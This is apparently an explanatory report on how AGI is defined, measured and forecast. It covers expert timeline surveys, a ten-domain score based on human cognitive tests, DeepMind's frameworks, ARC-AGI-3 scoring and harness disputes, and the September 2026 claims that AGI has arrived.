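| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The often-quoted median of 2050 therefore corresponds to an overall chance of only about 40%. If the conditional chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 62.5% around 2057, which brings the overall chance to 50%.

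Multiplying the medians is only approximate because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. In an invented example, one expert gives agreement before 2100 a 95% chance and, if it happens, a 60% chance of happening by 2039. A second expert gives 80% and 10%, and a third gives 40% and 25%. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But the experts' overall chances for 2039 are 57%, 8% and 10%, and the median of those is 10%. The multiplication would be exact if the experts most confident in AGI also gave the earliest dates, all the way down the ranking. That is probably true to some extent, so 20% may be close, but confirming it would require the individual answers.

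It is still puzzling that a panel forecasting desk work gave a later date than researchers forecasting all work. Removing the condition widens the gap from eight years to about fifteen. Some features of the LEAP question push its date back, notably the 90th percentile, the need for a commercial product and the wait for a majority. But HLMI requires robots, lower costs and success at every task, which should push its date back too, so the definitions alone can hardly explain why the desk-work date is later.

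More of the difference probably comes from who was surveyed and how. AI Impacts averages the curves of machine-learning researchers, so a confident minority can make its date earlier, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports the median of a more mixed group. LEAP panelists also had to consider every non-physical occupation against a detailed standard, which may have reminded them of hard cases, as the list of occupations did for FAOL.

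### The record of expert forecasts

New data tested one of LEAP's forecasts while the survey was still running. Experts had been asked to forecast the best time horizon METR would report by the end of 2026, meaning the length of software task a model can complete with 80% success. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In less than three weeks, the best time horizon had risen by most of what the median expert expected over eight months.

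The same experts gave 2030 as their median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success, and superforecasters gave 2028. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings. METR's first published estimate, in 2025, was one doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027. The experts may have expected progress to slow, but their date implies an abrupt slowdown, to a doubling time of nearly two years.

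They have underestimated AI progress before. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Todd compared forecasts with later progress on a wider set of questions and found the same pattern.

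A defender of the 2050 date can reply that benchmarks are a poor guide to jobs. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which the work of a hospital administrator or a diplomat often lacks. An expert could be badly wrong about the time horizon and still be right that the last few occupations will take decades to automate. This is a good reason to keep AGI dates well after benchmark dates, but not to leave them unchanged. If experts chose 2050 partly because of how fast they expected AI's software skills to improve, then learning that those skills are improving faster should make the date earlier.

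The panelists' views have changed slowly. In summer 2025, and again nine months later, LEAP asked them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who took both surveys, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Who answers, and when

The low response rate to AI Impacts' surveys has drawn criticism since at least the 2023 round. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers with little worry about AI risk were less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently. AI Impacts replies that its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, that it paid respondents, and that surveys with such long mailing lists typically get response rates of around 10%. It also found that respondents who had hardly thought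 about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate of the risk of extinction or similar as everyone else, 5%.

That is a convincing answer about extinction, but it has little bearing on the dates. The known biases tend to push the dates later. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person in the sample, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier than others. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because these companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. These staff see unreleased models before anyone else, but they also have a financial interest in optimism, so including more of them would change the average without necessarily making it more accurate.

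The answers from December 2024 were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. Respondents had not seen any model from 2025 or 2026, and the forecast date for HLMI has moved by 13 years in a single year before. The LEAP answers are more recent, but most panelists probably gave them before METR added Mythos.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a newer, small poll from October 2026. The news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. 22.3% said it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. In total, 66% thought it already existed or would within five years, although 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

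This poll doesn't show that expert timelines have collapsed since the spring. "A wide range" of tasks is a much lower bar than every non-physical occupation, and 103 people is a small sample. The poll also reports shares of researchers, while the other two surveys report probabilities. It does show how much an easier definition and a later date can together change the answer, but it can't separate their effects.

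The surveys imply fairly low chances of reaching each milestone by the end of 2030. For HLMI, the 2023 curve gives about 16% if the probability rises evenly between its 10% and 50% dates, and the December 2024 median gives about 17% if it rises evenly from zero. The same method gives 4% or 5% for FAOL. For LEAP's version of AGI, the chance must be below the 20% for 2039, and would be about 7% if it rose evenly from spring 2026. Given the experts' record on software and mathematics, that 7% is more likely to be too low than too high. The HLMI figure could be wrong in either direction because it also depends on robots.

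## A score for general intelligence built on human cognitive tests

The surveys define AGI by the work that machines could take over, which gives no way to measure how close an existing model is. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines it as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Psychologists have long tested such abilities in people. The paper scores models from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI, and gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%.

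Dan Hendrycks, who helped compile two of the benchmarks in the Metaculus questions, works at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. His co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of it; and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the score.

### Ten domains of ability

That theory is Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC), named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Its evidence comes from giving many people many different tests and checking which scores correlate. Someone who does well on one vocabulary test will usually do well on another, but may be poor at mentally rotating shapes. A statistical method called factor analysis uses these correlations to group tests that seem to draw on the same ability.

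The groups form three layers. The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as finding a path through a maze. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning and auditory processing. The top layer is a single general factor, *g*, included because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do better than average on the others.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities from McGrew's version of the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the physical ones, such as touch, smell and control of movement. They also combine general and specialist knowledge into one domain and split long-term memory into storage and retrieval. This leaves ten domains, each worth ten points.

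| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
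| Long-term memory storage | Recite a limerick heard two days earlier | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Choose the flat pattern that folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech in a noisy room | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as fast as a person | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

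Hendrycks and colleagues weight all ten domains equally, though they accept that other weights could be reasonable. They don't give reasoning more weight, even though reasoning tests predict people's results on other tests well, because the same may not be true of machines. Equal weights have some odd results, such as giving one point each to planning and keeping a musical beat.

### From test items to points

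For example, two of the ten points in the reasoning domain are for deduction. One sample puzzle lists who knows whom, who has a master's degree and who comes from Shanghai, and the model has to identify the person who must fit both descriptions. A model gets both points if it answers 86% of such puzzles correctly, about the human level, and if further checks suggest that it hasn't memorised the answers.

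Theory of mind, or working out what other people believe, is worth another two points. In one example, Mary takes a can of Pringles to the supermarket till, and the chips inside are mouldy. The model has to say whether she is likely to know this. Planning is worth one point, for problems such as scheduling a two-week trip to three cities around the available flights and a meeting with a friend.

One point for adaptation depends on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player sorts cards without knowing the rule and is told only "right" or "wrong" after each one. The rule then changes without warning, and the player has to notice the change and work out the new rule. A player who makes fewer than 15 errors earns the point.

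The remaining four points are for induction. The model has to complete grids of patterns known as Raven's Progressive Matrices, taken from two sets of puzzles that the researchers keep private. They test it once with pictures and once with verbal descriptions. For each format, a result below the human median earns no points, one between the 50th and 90th percentiles earns one point, and anything higher earns two.

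GPT-5 earned seven points in this domain, with full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, two of the four points for induction, and none for adaptation. GPT-4 earned no points.

Scores built this way move in jumps. A model at the 49th percentile on the matrices gets zero, and one at the 51st gets as much as one at the 89th. The jump is even more abrupt for visual reasoning, where a model gets two points only if it scores above 80% on each of five benchmarks, including one on reading clocks. A model that could rotate and fold any shape but kept misreading clocks would get neither point. So GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean it has 57% of an educated adult's intelligence.

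A full score is also harder to get than the definition suggests. Nine out of ten people would miss at least one point on Raven's matrices, and few could produce a short realistic video of a bear catching a fish, another of the tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone "highly proficient" across everything they test, rather than someone with a college degree. An AI could match a typical graduate in every domain and still score well below 100%.

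### Where GPT-5 lost its points

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, with gains in seven domains. The largest gains were in reasoning (seven points), followed by mathematics and hearing (six each). GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 in long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval or speed.

The tests of long-term storage start a new session so that the model can't reread the earlier conversation. In one, the model must match names to faces after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In others, it must still follow a user's preference for the Oxford comma after a week, or use a secret code that somebody taught it. GPT-5 scored zero out of ten. That looks harsh, because ChatGPT could already save notes about its users' preferences, which is close to what the Oxford comma test requires.

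Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call such notes a workaround. Their term for strengths that hide a weakness is "capability contortions", such as loading a company's entire code into a model's working memory because the model can't remember it from yesterday. In their view, this is expensive and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest that real long-term memory might come from a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. Many employers, however, would be satisfied with an AI that kept good notes instead.

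Vision, working memory and retrieval were GPT-5's next weakest domains after speed, at four points each. In vision, it earned two of the four points for perception, which means it was proficient in at least one of five skills, such as recognizing objects or spotting physically impossible events in a video, but not in all five. It earned two of the three points for generating images. It earned none for visual reasoning or for scanning complicated scenes, where the tasks include solving mazes and counting the fingers on a hand.

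Its hearing was better but uneven. It earned all four points for transcribing speech, including speech with background noise, and two of three for the quality of its own voice. But it earned none for telling apart similar nonsense words, keeping a rhythm or judging which of two notes was higher. GPT-4 scored zero in both domains because Hendrycks and colleagues counted it as unable to see or hear.

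These scores describe models from March 2023 and August 2025, not the frontier models of late 2026. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still takes its frontier model's scores from the original table. Newer models would probably do better at vision and speed, but their progress on other benchmarks is a poor guide to their total score. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proved new theorems would score no higher there.

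The definition is a list of tasks rather than an automatic test, so anyone can rescore a model, but two graders may disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable.

### Why 90% could still mean failure

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the AGI score is an arithmetic mean. Strength in one domain can therefore make up for weakness in another, though in practice it often can't. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in long-term storage would score 90%. If it worked as a bookkeeper, each day it would have forgotten its clients, the previous day's corrections and the invoice it had promised to chase. Someone would have to brief it again every day, and it could never get better at the job.

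Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example and recommend publishing the whole profile with the score. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which seems to call for scoring a system by its weakest domain instead. A compromise is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. It falls sharply when any one score is low.

| Profile | Average | Geometric mean | Weakest domain |
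|---|---|---|---|
| Nine domains at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Nine domains at 100%, one at 10% | 91% | 79% | 10% |
| All ten domains at 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | 0% |

No single number works well here. The average barely changes when the forgetful system gains its first point for memory, although that point might matter more than any other. The geometric mean rises from 0% to 79%, which is surely too much for one point. The weakest-domain rule gives GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same low score, which hides all the progress OpenAI made between them.

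*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) combines two of these ideas. It scores each family of abilities, such as memory or social interaction, by a system's worst result on any of the relevant test batteries. A system reaches a given level only if it passes a threshold in every family. This standard is strict, but the paper reports each family separately, so readers can at least see which one is holding a system back.

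The choice of formula affects only scores below 100%, because a system can average 100% only if every domain, including its weakest, is at 100%. AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it therefore arrives only when a system has reached 100% in all ten domains. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the definition this way and finds that the models tested in 2025 fail because their profiles are uneven. It also notes that the definition leaves unclear whether answering when prompted is enough. A system might pass every test but never start work on its own.

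### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

Google DeepMind researchers have tried to avoid a single score. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates performance (how well a system does a task) from generality (the range of tasks it does that well). A chess program, for example, can have superhuman performance and almost no generality.

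The lowest level of AGI, "Emerging", is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and "Expert" AGI reaches at least the 90th. The second-highest level requires the 99th percentile, and the highest requires better performance than any human. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, also describes these top two levels. The percentiles include only people who have the relevant skill, so an AI's English essays are compared only with those of fluent writers.

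Morris and colleagues placed the language models of September 2023 at the Emerging level. Those models were already Competent at short essays and simple programs, but not at most tasks. The researchers think the Competent level best fits many older ideas of AGI.

The word "most" makes this scheme less demanding than the ten-domain score. A system that did everything well except judge music and keep a beat could be a Competent AGI, while Hendrycks and colleagues would give it at most 98%. But Morris and colleagues consider the ability to learn new skills a prerequisite for generality, so the bookkeeper with no memory might fail here as well.

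According to the review *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme divides systems into only "narrow" and "general". They propose five levels of generality, the highest being an AI that can do the full range of human cognitive tasks. This is a fair correction, because the difference between a model that can do a tenth of office work and one that can do half matters a great deal to office workers, yet both models fall short of "most".

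*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) presents a second DeepMind framework, which looks more like the CHC approach. It also has ten parts, called faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

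Researchers would give a system private tasks that it cannot have seen in training, and give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show what percentage of these adults the system beats in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that scores above the median in all ten faculties to do well in many real situations. A score below the median in any faculty counts as a significant weakness.

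This is a better comparison with people than fixed pass marks, but all the profiles so far are imaginary. Burnell and colleagues say good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework and launched a competition on Kaggle, a data-science website, to build the missing tests.

### How each framework treats the body

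Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and moving parts. A model must identify which way a zip should move to close a suitcase, but it doesn't have to move the zip. The speed tests include moving a mouse pointer, which the model can do with a virtual mouse.

In the 2023 levels, Morris and colleagues say that physical ability makes a system more general but is not necessary for AGI. The 2026 framework is harder to interpret. It lists control of a body or robot as part of generation, but covers touch and smell only briefly because their importance for intelligence is unclear. Simply averaging the tasks within each faculty would repeat the problem with averages, because a system that writes and speaks superbly could beat the human median for generation without being able to move anything.

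CHC theory doesn't specify whether a generality score should include sensory and motor ability, so researchers have to choose. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also bases its score on the theory, but gives those abilities half of the total. A language model with perfect marks for thinking and none for sensing and moving would get 50%.

### Whether human tests work on machines

CHC theory groups abilities by how test results vary among people, and machines' results may not follow the same pattern. If someone can repeat a long list of words, psychologists can infer something about how much that person can hold in mind while doing other things. A language model has the whole list in front of it as text, so repeating it perfectly may be weak evidence of the model's other abilities. A model may also have seen the test, or one very like it, during training.

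Fletcher and Vu Khan add that tests usually have clear questions and fixed rules, whereas people often show intelligence in situations with conflicting goals, missing information and unclear norms. They consider any single measure a poor proxy for the variety of human competence.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this. They say reasoning tests may not predict an AI's other abilities as they do in people, and they treat Raven's matrices only as a direct measure of abstract reasoning. They recommend rewording questions and using similar ones to catch memorised answers. They usually treat a high benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient, so a grader can still refuse the points if a model fails on new examples of the same task.

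This is a good reply to the worry about memorised answers, but it gives up much of what made CHC attractive. The century of evidence behind the theory shows that a short test can reveal a broad ability *in people*. If that isn't true of machines, CHC is mainly a well-chosen checklist of things an AI should be able to do, which is still useful, particularly for finding gaps. An AI that can't recall yesterday's conversation has a real problem, whatever psychologists think of the test, but a perfect score would be weaker evidence that an AI could cope with an unfamiliar job.

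Burnell and colleagues have similar doubts about their own framework. They think that some parts of human cognition may not matter in machines, and that machines will have abilities outside the ten faculties. They also say that researchers still need to show how a weakness in each faculty affects real work.

Their approach to tools could change the results as much as the choice of tests. They would assess the whole system, including its built-in tools, and let the human participants use the same tools. Hendrycks and colleagues ban external tools from the memory tests. An AI with an excellent automatic notebook could therefore be rated as having a strong memory in one framework and none in the other.

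### What the score implies about dates

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues considered a score of 100% unlikely within the next year because of unsolved problems such as hallucination and continual learning. They say the score doesn't directly predict automation, and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

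Scores for two models are too few to project when AGI will arrive. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that pace it would reach 100% in early 2029. But AGI requires full marks in all ten domains, and storage, retrieval and speed didn't improve at all. Projecting each domain separately would therefore mean that AGI never arrives, though a new kind of memory could fill the largest gap quickly. Neither the ten-domain score nor DeepMind's frameworks give a probability of AGI by the end of 2030.

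## ARC-AGI-3: generality as learning new tasks quickly

The ten-domain score mostly measures what a system can already do. François Chollet would rather measure how quickly it learns something new. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games without instructions. The best AI model scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another.

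### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its initial knowledge, its amount of experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has practiced. He uses chess as an example. Nobody is born knowing the game, so someone who plays it well must be a good learner and could probably learn other things too. But a chess program may owe all its skill to its programmers, so its victories are not evidence that it could learn anything else.

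His formula averages over all the tasks *T* in the chosen range:

*I* = average over *T* of [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ Pr(*C*) × *GD* ÷ (*P* + *E*) ]

- *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and *ω* is the value of reaching it.
- *C* is a course of practice that gets the system to that level, and Pr(*C*) is its probability. The formula adds up all such courses, so a system that learns the task only some of the time scores lower.
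- *GD*, the generalization difficulty, runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the solution missing from both the system's initial knowledge and the simplest program that does perfectly in practice. A spelling test that contains only the practised words has a *GD* of zero.
- *P* stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system had at the start.
- *E* is experience, the relevant new information that the system receives. A repeated lesson counts again if the system failed to absorb it the first time.

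Suppose two systems always learn a task to the same standard. Both start with priors of 0.2, and the *GD* is 0.4. The first needs 0.6 of experience, so its ratio is 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6), or 0.5. The second needs 1.4 because it has to repeat some lessons, so its ratio is 0.25. A third system has the whole solution built in, so its *GD* is zero and it scores zero, even though it performs as well as the others. By this definition, a machine that had memorized 10,000 tasks could be less intelligent than one that knew none of them but could learn any of them in an afternoon.

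Nobody can calculate the formula's value for a real system, because it depends on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and no general method can find that length. Chollet's tests are practical substitutes.

Like Goertzel, Chollet denies that anything can be general in an absolute sense. For example, people easily find a nearly shortest route through a handful of points, but they do worse than a very simple computer method at finding the longest one. He therefore measures generality over the range of tasks humans can do. The ARC Prize Foundation accordingly defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

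*On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue about Chollet's paper, reasonably questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim to have the one true definition, and he agrees that testing a skill directly is right for anyone who needs only that skill.

### A game without instructions

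Two earlier ARC-AGI tests used still puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3 uses turn-based games. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how they work:

1. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells.
2. The player chooses an action. Depending on the game, this may be one of five keys, an undo command or a click on a cell. Nobody explains what the actions do.
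3. The grid changes and then stays still until the next action, so quick reflexes don't help.
4. From these changes, the player has to work out the rules and what counts as winning.
5. Completing a level opens the next one, which combines the earlier rules with new ones.

The designers kept words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. Players need only basic ideas about objects, space, simple physics and things that pursue goals. An AI model is told in a short prompt that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and that it must reply with an action.

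Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. The foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of the ten completed every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, which does not imply that a typical person would solve them all. The median successful attempt took about eight minutes. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and the rest are private, including 55 "semi-private" ones that the foundation uses to test commercial models.

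### How the score works

To score a level, the foundation divides the human baseline by the number of actions the AI took, then squares the result. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. In the paper's example, a person needs 10 actions and an AI needs 100, so the AI gets (10/100)², or 1%. With 20 actions it would get 25%. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score. An AI that beats the baseline can score up to 115% on a level, but no more than 100% on a game.

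Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth five fifteenths. If an AI matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never completes the fifth, its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 47%.

An AI that completed every level of every game but always took twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25%, so the result is not the share of games solved.

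### From 0.5% to 99.9%

At launch, the human baseline was the second-best of ten players, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the top AI score, 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation's April revision uses the median player as the baseline and puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first at 0.50%.

| Model | 2026 | Standard conditions | With the provider's own context management |
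|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Alberto's newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the score for Opus 4.8, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the score for Opus 5. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both of Astra's scores, which are on the semi-private games.

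Astra, run at its maximum reasoning setting with its provider's context management, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the foundation, which had expected AI to need much more exploration than people, even in games the AI could solve.

Nobody appears to have published an official score for a model newer than Astra. *VISTA* (2026), an October paper on a visual harness for the games, tests Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ones. The foundation keeps public-game results off its official leaderboard because developers can prepare for those games.

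### Which of Astra's scores counts

A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's Standard harness keeps any notes the model writes but discards its hidden reasoning after each action. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning too and uses "compaction", which summarizes the older parts of a long conversation so the model can still use them.

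OpenAI had already complained about the standard conditions. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in one game, no frontier model got past the first level on the official leaderboard, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and compaction. The model's overall scores of 7.8% and 38.3% may not be directly comparable, since the second is nearly five times the first but OpenAI describes the gain as a tripling.

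The case for using the Standard harness score of 62.7% is that every company's model has to work under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. With effort set to "none", there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain presumably came from a fuller record of the game.

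But the people who set the human baseline could remember what they were thinking one move earlier. An AI that has to reconstruct its plan from notes has a different and harder task. The adapter also contains no advice about the games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses built for the test but accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided testers report the settings and the cost.

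His distinction matters because custom harnesses can produce high scores that don't transfer. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with earlier models, while the 99.9% is more useful for judging whether an AI product can learn these games as efficiently as people. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes the two kinds of score, a mistake TNW admits making in its launch coverage.

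The dispute also casts doubt on the low scores from March. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes an experiment that rebuilt the logic of five public games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.4% on the official test, averaged 29 steps per level in the text versions, compared with 47 for humans. The conversion was crude and covered only five games, but the result suggests that part of the original difficulty was in seeing and spatial reasoning rather than in learning rules.

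### Fast learning or long preparation

Chollet's formula divides by priors as well as experience, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions within the game. The games therefore have to be new to the model for the score to measure how quickly it learns. If a company trained its model on thousands of similar games, the model might need few actions because it had already practiced.

The foundation believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with its earlier puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used 3 for green and 6 for magenta. These are the codes used in ARC puzzle files, but the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the test.

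Some evidence suggests that ARC-AGI-3 has the same problem. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public. The Decoder reports that Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

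ARC Prize credits Opus 5's lead to stronger reasoning. The private games differ from the public ones by design, so memorised solutions can't explain the scores. People have had practice too, since many have played video games for years. But nobody appears to have published a check like Ning's for Astra, so it is hard to tell how much of Astra's efficiency would carry over to a different kind of task.

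### What a perfect score leaves untested

When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that saturating it would not prove AGI, and it has not claimed that Astra is AGI. The games are small, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a fixed goal. ARC Prize says that this does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. For its next tests, it is considering open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. Case and Danger say in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that the subject of ARC-AGI-4 is open-ended innovation. Every ARC-AGI-3 level already has a winning state to find, so the player does not have to decide which question is worth asking, as a scientist does.

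The benchmark also doesn't test long-term memory. Human attempts lasted at most 30 minutes, so an AI could do equally well and forget everything by the next day. The score leaves out cost too. Astra was as efficient as a human in the number of moves it used, but its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human participants received roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses.

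The foundation's definition covers *any* skill a human can learn, and one family of games can't establish that a system meets it. That justifies searching for a harder test, though critics could call it moving the goalposts. The bigger weakness of this approach is that it gives no point at which anyone could declare success, except perhaps when designers can no longer find something that people learn more easily than machines.

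### How long tests of generality last

AI models took about five years to do well on Chollet's first ARC test. Making language models larger barely helped, and The Decoder reports that GPT-4.5 reached only about 10%, while people consistently scored above 95%. OpenAI's o3 made the breakthrough in December 2024, using extra reasoning on each puzzle. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and Opus 5 scored 90.4% on it 16 months later. Models took about six months to do well on ARC-AGI-3 if the 99.9% counts, though they still have some room to improve under standard conditions.

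Three tests are too few to establish a trend, especially since the third had a different format from the first two. But they show that forecasters shouldn't treat a near-zero score as a sign that success is years away. In July, Alberto extended the line on the chart and projected saturation by the end of the year. Astra reached it in September with the Provider Adapter.

The scoring makes such jumps likely. A model that takes four times as many actions as a human scores about 6% on a level, while one that takes the same number scores 100%. ARC Prize also found that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people. Before that point, a model that is close to understanding the game scores barely higher than one that is nowhere near it.

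A model beating a test should still change an AGI forecast, but the size of the change depends on what the forecaster expected. Suppose a forecaster gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and thought a model had a 60% chance of beating ARC-AGI-3 this quickly if AGI would arrive by then and a 30% chance if it wouldn't. The result should raise the forecast to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.24), or about 33%. If the forecaster had said 50% instead of 30%, because designers pick weaknesses that companies then work hard to fix, the forecast should rise only to about 23%.

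Astra's result weakens one argument for expecting AGI late, that models need far more practice than people to learn something unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3 gives no probability of AGI by the end of 2030.

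## The claim of September 2026 that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. OpenAI's charter defines AGI, but nobody has shown that Astra meets that definition.

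### What Brockman, Huang and OpenAI claimed

Brockman was more hedged than the headlines. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that one of three models would cross most people's threshold for AGI: the previous model, Astra or the next one.

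He also came close to giving a criterion in that interview. For him, what matters is whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, and whether it stores what it learns in its weights or in written notes is a detail. Hendrycks and colleagues, who gave GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term memory storage, would probably disagree that the storage method is a detail.

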